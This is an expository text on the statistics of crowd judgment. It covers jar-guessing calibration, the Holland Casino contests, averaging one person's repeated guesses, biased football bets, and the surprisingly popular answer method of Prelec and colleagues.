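Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, based a general model of crowds on the pull towards the usual. In the model, everyone judging an ox starts from the weight of a typical ox and then looks at cues, such as the animal's height or how far its ribs show. Each cue indicates that the ox is heavier or lighter than usual, and each person reads it correctly with probability p. A correct reading moves the guess one step in the direction the cue points, and a misreading moves it one step the other way.

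The average guess then moves only a fraction, 2p − 1, of the way from the typical value to the truth. Suppose a typical jar holds 500 beans, this one holds 1,000, and people read four cues out of five correctly (p = 0.8). The crowd's mean will be 500 + 0.6 × 500 = 800, however many people guess. A crowd's mean is right only if the jar is typical or nobody misreads a cue.

Nash's model also implies that the skew of the guesses indicates the direction of the crowd's error. If nearly all the cues point upward, most people guess fairly close to the truth, and the few who misread several cues guess much lower. A long low tail therefore goes with an estimate that is too low. For an unusually small object, a long high tail goes with an estimate that is too high. Nash hoped that people could use this skew to correct a crowd's estimate before anyone knew the answer.

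He thought Galton's contest fitted the model, since the low guesses were further off than the high ones and the ox was probably unusually heavy for its time. But the mean guess was exactly right, and under the model it should have been too low.

For a proper test, Nash gathered 3,053 surveys in which economists had forecast American output, unemployment, inflation or housing construction, and divided them into six sets. In all six, the economists' mean was too low when the outcome was unusually high and too high when it was unusually low. This is weaker support than it looks, because forecasters who used all the available information perfectly would show the same pattern. They still couldn't foresee everything that moves an economy, and an unforeseen boom makes the outcome high and the forecast too low at the same time.

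Any correction would depend on the link between lopsidedness and error. That link had the predicted direction in all six sets, with correlations from −0.01 to −0.37, but was statistically significant in only three. The spread of the forecasts was also predicted not to depend on how unusual the outcome was, but it rose with unusual outcomes in five of the six sets. Nash suggested that real crowds mix experts with novices. When something unusual happened, the experts would follow the truth while the novices stayed near the typical value, which would widen the spread.

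Reia and Fontanari objected that Nash had pooled forecasts for the current quarter with forecasts for a year ahead, which are much less accurate and more spread out. When they separated 604 surveys about American output by how far ahead the economists were forecasting, the correlations between lopsidedness and error were 0.01, −0.03 and −0.12, none significant at the 5 percent level. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, found a correlation of 0.03 across 15,455 forecasting contests. They compared only the sizes of the lopsidedness and the error, not their directions, so their result bears less directly on Nash's prediction.

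The model fits the jars badly too. It implies that guesses have a long high tail when the object is unusually small, in which case the mean and the median should both be too high. The jar of 27,852 beads produced a very long high tail, yet the fitted median is about half the true number. Nash also expected novices' guesses to be symmetrical, but these were skewed even though few people are experts at counting beads. People may well rely on a typical value when they judge a jar, but the shape of their guesses doesn't show how far off the crowd is.

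### Round numbers

People also distort a crowd estimate by answering in round numbers. *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds* (Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,805 people in Japan. In one, people saw a picture of dots for five seconds and estimated how many there were, from 0 to 1,000. In the other, they estimated facts such as the height of Mont Blanc. One group typed a number, and six groups marked a point on various scales.

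People who typed their answers gave a round number, such as a multiple of 100, on an average of 5.5 of the nine dot questions, while people who used a scale did so about once. The typed answers were the best on some questions and the worst on others, depending on whether a popular round number was near the truth. Overall, large crowds were about equally accurate in either format.

Rounding made small groups less accurate. Honda and colleagues simulated groups of 2 to 50 people and estimated how quickly each format approached its best accuracy as the group grew. Typed answers were the slowest on all nine dot questions and on eight of the eleven factual ones. Rounding therefore acts mainly like extra noise and only occasionally like a shared bias.

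Rounding matters more for a median, which is one of the guesses if the number of guessers is odd. If everyone guessing at a jar of 659 objects typed a multiple of 100, the median would be one too, and the typical underestimate would make it 500 or 600. The correction that Kao and colleagues devised would not turn either figure into exactly 659.

### Correcting the estimate

That correction relies on calibration. The researchers first measured how people misjudge jars whose contents they already knew, and then ran the relationship backwards for a new jar. For the median, this takes only a rearrangement of the first line:

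J = exp((ln(median) − 0.68) / 0.87)

Suppose a new crowd's median guess is 1,000. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.908. Subtracting 0.68 leaves 6.228, and dividing by 0.87 gives 7.158. Converting this back from a logarithm gives a corrected estimate of 1,285. The same steps take a median of 559 back to 659, a median of 500 to 579, and a median of 600 to 714.

The correction removes the shared bias, but dividing by 0.87 also enlarges chance errors. A median that is 10 percent too high by luck becomes an estimate about 12 percent too high. For the jar of 659, the fitted lines imply that a crowd of 100 would cut its typical error from roughly 19 percent to 11 percent by correcting its median. A crowd of ten would gain almost nothing, because its median would typically be off by about 32 percent with or without the correction.

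The mean takes a little more algebra, because it depends on both lines. If M is the mean guess and L stands for ln J, then ln M = μ + σ²/2 becomes

0.0128 L² + 0.822 L + 0.725 = ln M

This quadratic equation has one positive solution for any realistic M. A mean of 735 gives L = 6.49, or 659 objects.

Kao and colleagues also devised a maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses every guess. For each possible number of objects, the two lines specify a lognormal distribution of guesses. The estimate is the number whose distribution makes the actual guesses most probable. It depends on the spread of the guesses as well as their centre. Widely scattered guesses make a large number more likely, because guesses vary more when there are more objects.

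### How much the corrections helped

Kao and colleagues simulated 10,000 crowds of 4 to 512 people guessing how many objects were in jars that held about 55 to 22,000. They compared each new estimate with five standard ones: the mean, the median, the geometric mean, the average of the mean and the median, and a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of the guesses. The new estimates were closer to the truth in 58 to 78 percent of these comparisons, where 50 percent would be a tie. The maximum-likelihood estimate did best, followed by the corrected mean and then the corrected median.

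The simulation favoured the corrections, because the researchers drew the guesses from the same lines they used to correct them. They also tested the corrections on real guesses. They repeatedly took ten guesses at one jar, fitted the lines to all the remaining guesses and tried to estimate the number of objects from the ten. The corrected median and the maximum-likelihood estimate still beat all five standard averages, but the corrected mean beat only three of them, and no estimate beat any other in more than 62 percent of their pairings. The weaker result is not surprising, because crowds of ten are small enough for noise to hide much of the benefit.

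Even this test was fairly easy in one respect, because the guesses used to fit the lines included other people's guesses at the same jar. It showed that the correction works for new guessers, but not that it works for a new jar. With the Brazilian students' jar, the correction would change the mean guess from 531 candies to 474, further from the true 636. The same question comes up on a much larger scale with the casino glass in the next section.

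Calibration takes relatively few guesses. In the simulations, the maximum-likelihood estimate outperformed the median and the geometric mean once the researchers had 20 guesses at jars with known contents, and it outperformed all five standard averages after 80. The corrected mean needed at least 105 guesses and the corrected median at least 175. With real guesses, all three needed about 200. Collecting that many is a modest effort for somebody who expects to run many similar contests, but not for somebody with a single jar.

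The corrections did worse than simpler averages when few people guessed at a very full jar. For four guesses at 22,000 objects, the best choice depended on how large an error was acceptable. The geometric mean was the least likely of the eight estimates to fall within 40 percent of the truth, but the most likely to fall within any margin of 75 percent or more. It tends to be too low, and an underestimate can't be off by more than 100 percent, while an estimate scaled up from four scattered guesses can be off by several hundred percent.

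### Seeing other people's guesses

All of this assumes that people guess alone. In the second half of the Princeton experiment, the 602 people who had guessed at the jar of 659 could revise their answers. A screen showed each of them a number described as the average of 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 or 100 earlier guesses, but the computer had made it up. For half the people, the number was between half their guess and their guess. For the other people, it was between their guess and twice their guess. Only the second guess counted towards the prize.

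Kao and colleagues invented the "averages" so they could vary how far each one was from a person's guess, regardless of how good the guess was. With real averages, the people furthest away would mostly be those who had guessed worst.

Of the 602, 231 kept their first answer. The others moved part of the way, and the researchers measured how far with a weight α:

ln(second guess) = α ln(number shown) + (1 − α) ln(first guess)

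The weight α ranges from 0, when a person ignores the number shown, to 1, when they adopt it. Someone who first guesses 500, sees 1,000 and gives the two equal weight (α = 0.5) changes their guess to about 707, the geometric mean.

People were more likely to revise their guess when the number they were shown was higher than their own. Those who revised gave the number less weight the further it was below their guess, but the weight changed little as the number rose further above it. Kao and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may arise because guesses vary more for larger numbers, so people may be less sure of themselves when they think a number is large. People also gave more weight to an average of many guesses than to an average of a few, although the size of the supposed group did not affect whether they revised at all.

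People who kept their first answer were no more accurate than those who revised it. This counts against identifying the experts in a crowd by their unwillingness to revise, at least for jar estimates, where few people have any expertise.

Kao and colleagues then simulated how these habits would affect a crowd. In the simulation, 64 people made independent guesses and revised them ten times, each time seeing the average of everyone else's guesses. The simulated jars held about 55, 1,100 and 22,000 objects, though the researchers had measured the habits only on the jar of 659. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the best of the eight for independent guesses, became much less accurate, especially for the fullest jar. One likely reason is that it uses the spread of the guesses to estimate the number of objects, and the spread shrinks when people move towards one another's guesses.

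The corrected mean hardly changed at any of the three sizes. Shrinking the spread shortens the high tail and lowers the mean, while people's readiness to follow higher numbers raises the mean, so the two effects may roughly cancel. The corrected mean is therefore the safest of the three corrections for a crowd whose members may have talked to each other, although someone can also steer people deliberately through what they see, as the Zurich experiment will show.

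## The casino glass: 1.2 million guesses that did not converge

The jar contests in Princeton and Santa Fe had 812 participants. A Dutch casino chain ran a similar contest three times and collected nearly 1.2 million guesses, so its records show how much a very large crowd's size improves its estimate.

Holland Casino, which is owned by the Dutch state, held the contests in the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Every visitor received a voucher with a login code for entering a guess at a casino terminal or online. They had to guess how many objects were in a transparent plastic container, shaped like a champagne glass, just inside the entrance. It held imitation pearls in 2013, pearls and diamonds in 2014 and casino chips in 2015, and the number was the same at every casino. The closest guess won €100,000. Sixteen people shared the prize in 2013, and one person won it in each of the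 other two years. All the winners guessed the exact number.

The economists van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed every entry. A university press release, *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017), gives 1.2 million as the number of participants, but that is the number of guesses. Between 155,000 and 164,000 different people played each year, and some guessed ten times or more.

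### Two averages of the same guesses

| Year | Objects | Guesses | True number | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Guesses that the geometric mean beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Pearls | 369,260 | 12,564 | 74,936 (+496%) | 10,168 (−19%) | 90% |
| 2014 | Pearls and diamonds | 388,352 | 23,363 | 104,209 (+346%) | 15,986 (−32%) | 84% |
| 2015 | Casino chips | 407,622 | 22,186 | 224,278 (+911%) | 41,278 (+86%) | about 50% |

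The arithmetic mean was between 4.5 and 10 times the true number and was more accurate than only 10 to 14 percent of the individual guesses. For this many objects, the lines that Kao and colleagues fitted to the jar estimates predict a mean only 20 to 26 percent too high and a median 42 to 47 percent too low, which would make the mean the better choice.

The casino guesses were much more scattered than the jar guesses, and scatter makes the mean less accurate. Among the roughly 60,000 people a year who guessed more than once, the average squared error of the first guess, measured on logarithms, was between 3.07 and 3.45. Its square root is about 1.8, so a typical guess was too high or too low by a factor of about six. The long tail of high guesses raised the arithmetic mean to between 5.4 and 7.4 times the geometric mean, compared with the little over twice that the jar lines would imply.

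In his inaugural lecture, *Keuzes in het wild* ("Choices in the wild"), van den Assem (2017) suggested that people estimate such quantities by the number of digits, deciding whether there are a thousand pearls, ten thousand or a hundred thousand. The geometric mean suits such guesses because it averages their logarithms, which roughly count the zeros. He called its performance reasonably good, which is fair for 2013 and 2014, but in 2015 the geometric mean was nearly twice the true number.

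The geometric mean's errors were far too large to be due to chance. If each player had guessed once, the standard error would have been about half a percent, and van Dolder and van den Assem got similar results when they used only first guesses. In 2015 the log of the geometric mean was 0.62 too high, which gives a squared error of 0.39 for the whole crowd. Subtracting this from the individuals' average squared error of 3.45 leaves a variance of about 3.1. The geometric mean of ten randomly chosen players' guesses would typically have been off by a factor of 2.3, and that of 100 by a factor of 1.9. All 407,622 guesses together were off by a factor of 1.86, so guesses beyond the first hundred barely reduced the error.

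This error is easy to miss on a chart of squared errors. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* concluded from the casino results that the error of a large crowd seems to approach zero. A squared error of 0.39 looks small beside 3.45, but it corresponds to an estimate 86 percent too high.

As with the Brazilian students' book, the group estimate's rank among individual guesses is a poor guide to its accuracy. The geometric mean of 2014 was more accurate than 84 percent of the guesses, but it was nearly a third too low.

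### Why the direction changed

The glass held almost the same number of objects in 2014 and 2015, but the crowd's geometric mean rose from 15,986 to 41,278. A bias that depends only on the number of objects can't explain the increase. Several other explanations are possible, but all are conjecture.

The type of object may have affected the guesses. *Effect of 3-D depth structure, element size, and area containing elements* summarises experiments in which people judged a collection to be more numerous when its elements were small, spread over a large area, or spread out in depth. Changing from pearls to chips could therefore shift everyone's impression at once. But nobody measured whether the chips looked more numerous than the pearls, and if the chips were larger, they should, if anything, have looked less numerous.

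Hidden objects are another possible cause. In five experiments, *Underestimation of the number of hidden objects* found that people underestimated the number of objects they could not see, even though they accurately judged the number of visible objects and the proportion hidden. This would fit the low estimates of 2013 and 2014, but most of the chips must have been hidden too.

Joke entries are a more obvious explanation, since any visitor could guess for free. One entry of a billion would have raised the 2013 arithmetic mean by about 2,700 but the geometric mean by less than a hundredth of one percent. About one guess in six would have had to be a joke of a million to raise the 2015 geometric mean from the true number to 41,278. A surge of huge entries should also have widened the gap between the two averages, but the gap was narrowest in 2015. So jokes probably explain part of the arithmetic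 mean's error in every year, but not the change of direction.

Players could also talk to each other, and a rumour could have moved many of them the same way. In the Princeton experiment, people were more willing to follow numbers above their own guess than numbers below it, so conversation might push a crowd upward. But it would have had to do this in 2015 and not in the two earlier years, when the rules were the same. A rumour about the previous year's answer, 23,363, would have helped players, because that number was only 5 percent too high in 2015.

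### Moving the jar correction to the casino

The three contests are a hard test of the corrected median, which estimates the true number from a crowd's median by inverting the jar line. Neither research team tried this, but both published the necessary figures. The casino study doesn't give medians, so the test has to use the geometric mean instead, which is reasonable because the guesses were nearly lognormal.

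| Year | True number | Median implied by the jar line | Actual geometric mean | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 12,564 | 7,300 (−42%) | 10,168 (−19%) | 18,500 (+47%) |
| 2014 | 23,363 | 12,500 (−47%) | 15,986 (−32%) | 31,100 (+33%) |
| 2015 | 22,186 | 11,900 (−46%) | 41,278 (+86%) | 92,500 (+317%) |

The corrected estimate was no closer to the true number in any year. In 2014 the two estimates were about equally accurate. The original was 7,400 too low and the corrected one was 7,700 too high, which is slightly better as a ratio but slightly worse as a count. In 2013 the crowd guessed low, but by much less than the jar line implies, so the correction overshot. In 2015 the crowd's estimate was already about twice the true number, and the correction more than doubled it.

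The corrected mean, which did best in simulations of crowds whose members influence each other, does no better here. It corrects the three arithmetic means to about 55,000, 74,000 and 147,000, three to seven times the true numbers. It also takes the spread of the guesses from the jar line, but the casino guesses were far more spread out than that line predicts.

Kao and colleagues wrote that the corrections must first be "parametrized for a specific context", and the casino differed from the jars in many ways. Its players looked at a giant glass, and they could guess repeatedly, even over the internet.

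Calibrating on the casino's own contests would not have worked either. The crowd guessed 19 percent too low in the first year and 32 percent too low in the second, so an analyst might have multiplied the next geometric mean by 1.34 to correct for the typical shortfall. In 2015 this would have given about 55,500, or 2.5 times the true number. The crowd's estimate was higher in 2015 than in 2014 but the true number was lower, so no formula that turns a higher crowd estimate into a higher corrected one could have been right in both years.

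In the laboratory, a correction for underestimation has carried over from old questions to new ones. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, started from 98 questions in an earlier study, on which the logarithm of the median guess was about 0.91 times the logarithm of the true value. They then put 36 questions to 216 students. This slope was 0.88 for the half taken from the earlier study and 0.91 for the new half, a statistically indistinguishable difference. When they used the slope to choose which guesses to show other students, picking those likely to be nearest the truth, the group's second guesses improved more than when they picked guesses at random or from the middle.

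The slope of 0.9 that Jayles and colleagues found summarises many questions, and individual questions scatter around it. Somebody correcting dozens of estimates can expect to gain on average, even if some get worse, but the casino had only one glass a year. Dividing the logarithm of its geometric mean by 0.9, as Jayles and colleagues did with their medians, would have given about 28,000, 47,000 and 134,000 for the three glasses, each at least twice the true number.

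### One person's repeated guesses

Many players guessed more than once, so van Dolder and van den Assem could ask whether averaging one person's guesses improves accuracy, as averaging a crowd's guesses can. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes the experiment by Vul and Pashler that popularized this idea. They asked people eight general knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger for people who made the second guess three weeks later.

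Averaging the casino players' first and second guesses also reduced error. In 2013 the mean squared log error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. In 2015 the figures were 3.45, 3.30 and 2.96.

But adding a second person's guess improved the average much more than adding a second guess from the same person. Van Dolder and van den Assem calculated how many people's single guesses must be averaged to match the accuracy of one person's averaged guesses. The answer was between 1.4 and 1.7 people for five guesses, between 1.6 and 2.0 for ten, and between 1.6 and 2.1 for an unlimited number.

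Their model explains why the benefit stops there. It splits the logarithmic error of each guess into three parts:

error = b + u + v

Here b is the shared bias, as before. The personal bias u differs between people but stays the same each time a person guesses, for example because they always misjudge the depth of the glass. The random noise v changes with every guess. Both u and v average out across a crowd, but only v averages out across one person's guesses.

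If u has variance τ² and v has variance ω², the expected squared error is

b² + (τ² + ω²)/T for the average of T people's single guesses, and

b² + τ² + ω²/t for the average of t guesses by one person.

As t grows without limit, the last term disappears, leaving the person with b² + τ². Setting the two expressions equal gives T = 1 + ω²/τ². Players' later guesses tended to be better, so part of their improvement came from learning. To remove this effect, the researchers also averaged each person's guesses in random order. T then fell to about 1.5, which means the variance of personal bias was about twice that of random noise.

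Rough figures for 2015 are b² = 0.39, τ² = 2 and ω² = 1. The expected squared error is then 3.39 for one guess and 2.89 for the average of two guesses by the same person, close to the 2.96 that the players achieved. Averaging an unlimited number of guesses by that person would lower it to 2.39. Averaging one guess from each of two people would lower it to 1.89, and averaging an unlimited crowd would lower it to 0.39, the squared bias that everyone shares.

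Averaging two guesses from the same player helped more when the player had waited between them. When players entered both guesses at the same moment, the correlation between the guesses was above 0.8 and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent. When several weeks had passed, the correlation was about 0.5 and the reduction about 30 percent. The guesses also fell on opposite sides of the true number more often, in over 25 percent of cases instead of about 15 percent. The players chose their own delays, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. Even if waiting caused all of the gain, under the model, averaging any number of one person's guesses is at best as accurate as averaging the guesses of just under two people.

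Laboratory results on delay are mixed. Van Dolder and van den Assem note that a preregistered replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment did not find the benefit of waiting. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, people judged photographs of unfamiliar faces. Waiting a week did not make averaging a person's answers more useful, because answers given minutes apart already differed almost as much as answers given a week apart.

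Practice can remove the benefit of averaging one's own guesses. In the asterisk experiments, Fiechter and Kornell found that untrained people improved by averaging, but people who had practised with the right answers did not, because their guesses no longer varied enough. According to *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, asking people to make their second guess from the viewpoint of somebody who disagrees with them helps mainly when their first guess is far from the truth, which people seldom know in advance.

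In the press release, van Dolder advised that two colleagues with two projects should both work on each project rather than take one each. This dilutes each colleague's personal bias, but not any bias they share.

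## Football bets and the capital of Pennsylvania: questions with a tempting wrong answer

When a question has only two possible answers, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer, so errors cannot cancel out the way high and low guesses about a jar's contents do. The crowd's answer is the one with the most votes, and its accuracy depends on how likely a single person is to be right.

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how the size of a group affects its chance of reaching a correct majority. Suppose each person independently has a probability p of choosing the right answer. Adding voters makes a correct majority more likely if p is above one half and less likely if p is below it.

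| People voting | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Collecting more numerical guesses does not change a bias that the guessers share. In a vote, though, if each person is slightly more likely to choose the wrong answer than the right one, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

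### Bets against an unfair point spread

Betting on American football is a good test of this, because bettors usually choose between two answers. If fans could bet at even odds on which team would win, nearly everyone would back the stronger one, so bookmakers handicap it with a point spread. Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a blog post by the behavioural scientist Joseph Simmons, gives the example of a game between the New England Patriots, the favourite, and the Pittsburgh Steelers, the underdog, with a spread of 6.5 points. A bet on the Patriots paid off only if they won by more than 6.5 points. Otherwise, a bet on the Steelers paid off. Simmons explains that bookmakers mainly try to set the spread so that each bet has a 50 percent chance of winning.

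Point spreads are very accurate, and many people think they reflect bettors' collective prediction, so they seem to be a good example of crowd wisdom. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) tested whether bettors themselves are wise in an experiment that lasted a whole National Football League (NFL) season. Enthusiastic fans from different parts of the United States bet more than $20,000 on the games. The researchers had raised the spreads, so a bet on the favourite won only if the team won by more than a fair spread would require.

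Suppose the fair spread for a game is 6.5 points and the researchers raise it to 9.5. Winning margins scatter around fair spreads with a standard deviation of roughly 14 points, so the favourite would beat the raised spread only about 41 percent of the time. A crowd that could judge the teams even moderately well should therefore bet mostly on underdogs. Someone who knew nothing about football except that the spreads were too high should bet on the underdog every time.

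The crowd did the opposite and chose favourites 89 percent of the time, according to a press release on the study, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010). The researchers warned some bettors that they had increased the spreads, but those bettors still chose favourites 83 percent of the time. The bias also grew over the season, although the bettors could see the results of the games.

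Expertise and larger numbers don't seem to prevent the bias towards favourites. Simmons later entered a contest at the Wharton business school in which staff and students predicted 239 games against ordinary spreads. All his competitors chose significantly more favourites than underdogs. Shank's *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* found that in the real betting market, the share of bets on the favourite rises as more people bet. This may be because the games that attract the most bets also attract more casual fans, but there is no sign that later bettors balance out the earlier ones.

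### Why the bettors did not learn

*Intuitive Confidence* (Simmons and Nelson, 2006) argues that people deciding how to bet first answer an easier question, who will win, and usually pick the favourite. The spread should then make them reconsider, but it often doesn't, because an answer that comes to mind easily also feels right. People hold it confidently and drop it only if they have a strong reason to doubt it. When Simmons and Nelson lowered people's confidence in their first answer, for instance by changing the font of the question, the bias towards favourites shrank or disappeared.

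On this account, the warning failed because it was general. The bettors knew that favourites would usually lose against these spreads, but their intuition about each particular game was still that the stronger team was the better bet. Shank's data also fit this account. Bettors were less likely to choose the favourite when the spread was small, and so the winner was not obvious. They were also less likely to choose it when the spread was large, which may itself be a strong reason to doubt that the favourite will win by enough.

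Simmons and colleagues suggest that feedback did not help because of how people explain their wins and losses. If a bettor credits a win to good judgement and blames a loss on a late fumble, even a losing season will strengthen the habit of trusting first thoughts. The growing bias is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The feedback was also weak. In the example of the raised spread, a bettor who always chose the favourite would win 41 percent of the bets. In a week of 16 games, that bettor would average between six and seven wins, compared with eight from tossing a coin, and would still win at least half the bets in about one week out of three. Even somebody who kept an honest record would need many weeks to notice the difference.

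### Asking for a number instead

Simmons and colleagues removed the bias by asking people to estimate the point difference between the two teams, then working out which side of the spread each estimate fell on. These predictions were better than those of people who chose a side directly. The crowd therefore knew enough to bet well, and much of its shared bias came from the format of the question.

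Suppose fans' estimates of the favourite's winning margin average 6.5 points, which is correct, and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If they all compared their own estimate with the raised spread of 9.5, only about 27 percent would bet on the favourite. A crowd that overwhelmingly chooses the favourite is therefore not comparing its estimates with the spread. Someone who asks fans for their estimates instead of their bets can make the comparison for them.

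Asking for numbers doesn't always remove a bias towards strong teams. In *Goal-line oracles*, Madsen (2025) asked an average of 25 people a week to guess how many goals each team would score in the 380 English Premier League matches of the 2022–23 season. He compared their mean guesses with "expected goals", which adds up the chance of scoring from each shot a team takes (a penalty counts as 0.76). The crowd's guesses averaged 1.43 goals per team per match and expected goals averaged 1.48, a difference that was not statistically significant.

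That close agreement hid errors in opposite directions. The crowd overestimated the six traditionally biggest clubs by 0.28 goals a match, and underestimated newly promoted clubs by 0.22 and the remaining clubs by 0.19. It guessed 2.91 goals a match for Manchester City, whose expected goals averaged 2.22, and 1.37 for Brighton, whose average was 2.04. Some of this may be specific to one season, since Brighton did unusually well and Chelsea unusually badly. Madsen also recruited colleagues, friends and social media users interested in football, and some of them may have overrated their own clubs. Even so, the result suggests that a reputation for strength can distort estimates as well as choices, though it probably distorts estimates less.

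A question that asks for a number can also bias the answers by mentioning another number first, which psychologists call an anchor. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. Because these medians differ by 20 points, at least one was wrong by 10 points or more, and a larger group that had seen the same number would have made the same error.

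An anchor is a problem for crowds because everyone sees the same number. If each person saw a different random number, the pulls would partly cancel. If a question has to mention a number, the person asking can at least detect its influence by giving different numbers to two halves of the crowd.

Anchoring need not ruin the method that Simmons and colleagues used, because an anchor can pull estimates closer to the spread without pushing them past it. Suppose people read the raised spread of 9.5 just before estimating the winning margin, and it pulled every estimate a third of the way towards itself. The average would move from 6.5 to 7.5. That is a worse estimate of the margin, but it is still below the spread, so the crowd would still choose the underdog.

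### Why confidence does not identify the right answer

Some questions, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, can't be recast as a request for a number. Most people wrongly answer yes to this one. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, suggest that most who say yes remember only that Philadelphia is a large and historically important city in the state, and infer that it is the capital. Those who say no probably also know that the capital is Harrisburg.

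Giving more weight to the votes of confident people did not change the result in the Philadelphia data, because those who were right were about as confident as those who were wrong. The method would work if people who were right were clearly more confident.

Relying on confidence can make group answers worse. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, the psychologist Asher Koriat (2012) paired people who never met and took the answer of whichever member was more confident. This worked well on questions that most people got right, but on questions that most people got wrong, it did worse than the better member of the pair would have done alone. Koriat concluded that people tend to be more confident in the common answer, whether or not it is correct. If so, a misconception that most people share will also feel right to most of them.

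### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues instead asked each person to answer the question and to predict what percentage of other people would give each answer. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Suppose 65 percent of a crowd say that Philadelphia is the capital, and the crowd on average expects 75 percent to say so. "Yes" is then 10 points less popular than expected. "No" gets 35 percent of the votes when people expected 25, which is 10 points more. The rule chooses "no", although nearly two thirds of the crowd voted "yes".

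This works because the vote would differ between two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90 percent of people say so. In the other it is not, but 65 percent still say so because it is a famous city. People roughly know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 65 and 90 percent. The actual vote will be 65 percent if Philadelphia is not the capital, which is below nearly all the predictions, and 90 percent if it is, which is above them. The majority says yes in both worlds, but we can tell which one is real by whether the vote is above or below the predictions.

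Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that people usually think of a crowd's errors as noise, but often some evidence is widely known and some is known only to small groups. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. Those who answer yes expect nearly everyone to agree. People's predictions of how others will vote therefore contain information that the votes lack.

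Prelec and colleagues also proved that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always identify the correct answer. They compared the Philadelphia question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In an idealised model where people reason perfectly from what they know, the two questions can produce identical votes and confidence. The table gives the model's figures, including the average prediction.

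| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| People voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions differ between the two questions, so any rule that uses only the first three rows must give both the same answer and get one wrong. The rule that uses the predictions also needs no earlier questions with known answers, unlike the correction for jar guesses.

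### How much the rule improves on a majority vote

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items: the capitals of the 50 American states, which they asked three groups about; 80 general knowledge questions; 80 photographs of skin lesions, which dermatologists judged benign or malignant; and the prices of 90 artworks, which both professionals and laypeople judged. Overall, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people had also stated their confidence, it made 35.8 percent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2 percent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2 percent fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

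The art prices show how sensible individual judgements can produce a bad group judgement. People pricing an unfamiliar work reasonably assumed that it was probably cheap, since most art is. But everyone made the same assumption, so a vote counted it once for each voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly saying that it was worth more than $30,000, while the majority of professionals was right only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

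The gain varied widely by topic. The rule made 48 percent fewer errors than the majority on the state capitals but only 14 percent fewer on the general knowledge questions. Respondents to the general knowledge questions came from Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace that Simoiu and colleagues also used. On 81 percent of those questions, the average prediction was that each side would get 40 to 60 percent of the votes, compared with only 22 percent of the items in the other studies.

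Vague predictions weaken the rule because they make the majority's answer look surprisingly popular. In the Philadelphia example, people predicted on average that 75 percent would say yes, and 65 percent did. If more than 40 percent of the crowd had instead written 50 percent without thinking about it, the average prediction would have fallen below 65 percent and the rule would have chosen the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues regard this as a fairly harmless failure, since the rule then does no worse than the majority vote it replaces.

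The rule can also overturn a correct majority. If 90 percent of people answer an easy question correctly but the crowd expects 95 percent to, the wrong answer is surprisingly popular. This can't happen in the idealised model, where the crowd is large and people know how common each answer would be in each world. Real people can overestimate how widely others share their knowledge, so a small surprise is weaker evidence than a large one.

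Three other conditions matter in practice. Somebody in the crowd must have the relevant evidence, because the rule finds the best answer that the crowd's evidence supports, which may be wrong if evidence is missing or misleading. The crowd must be large enough that the gap between votes and predictions is unlikely to be due to chance. People must also predict honestly, since someone who wanted "no" to win could predict very few "no" votes to make its actual share look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards both accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers.

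Questions about the future are harder for the rule, because nobody knows who will win next Sunday's game the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Rutchick and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "Surprisingly Popular" Method Yield Accurate Crowdsourced Predictions?*, tested the rule on football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. Among people whom a test had identified as experts, it did slightly better than other ways of combining their predictions, a much smaller gain than on the state capitals.

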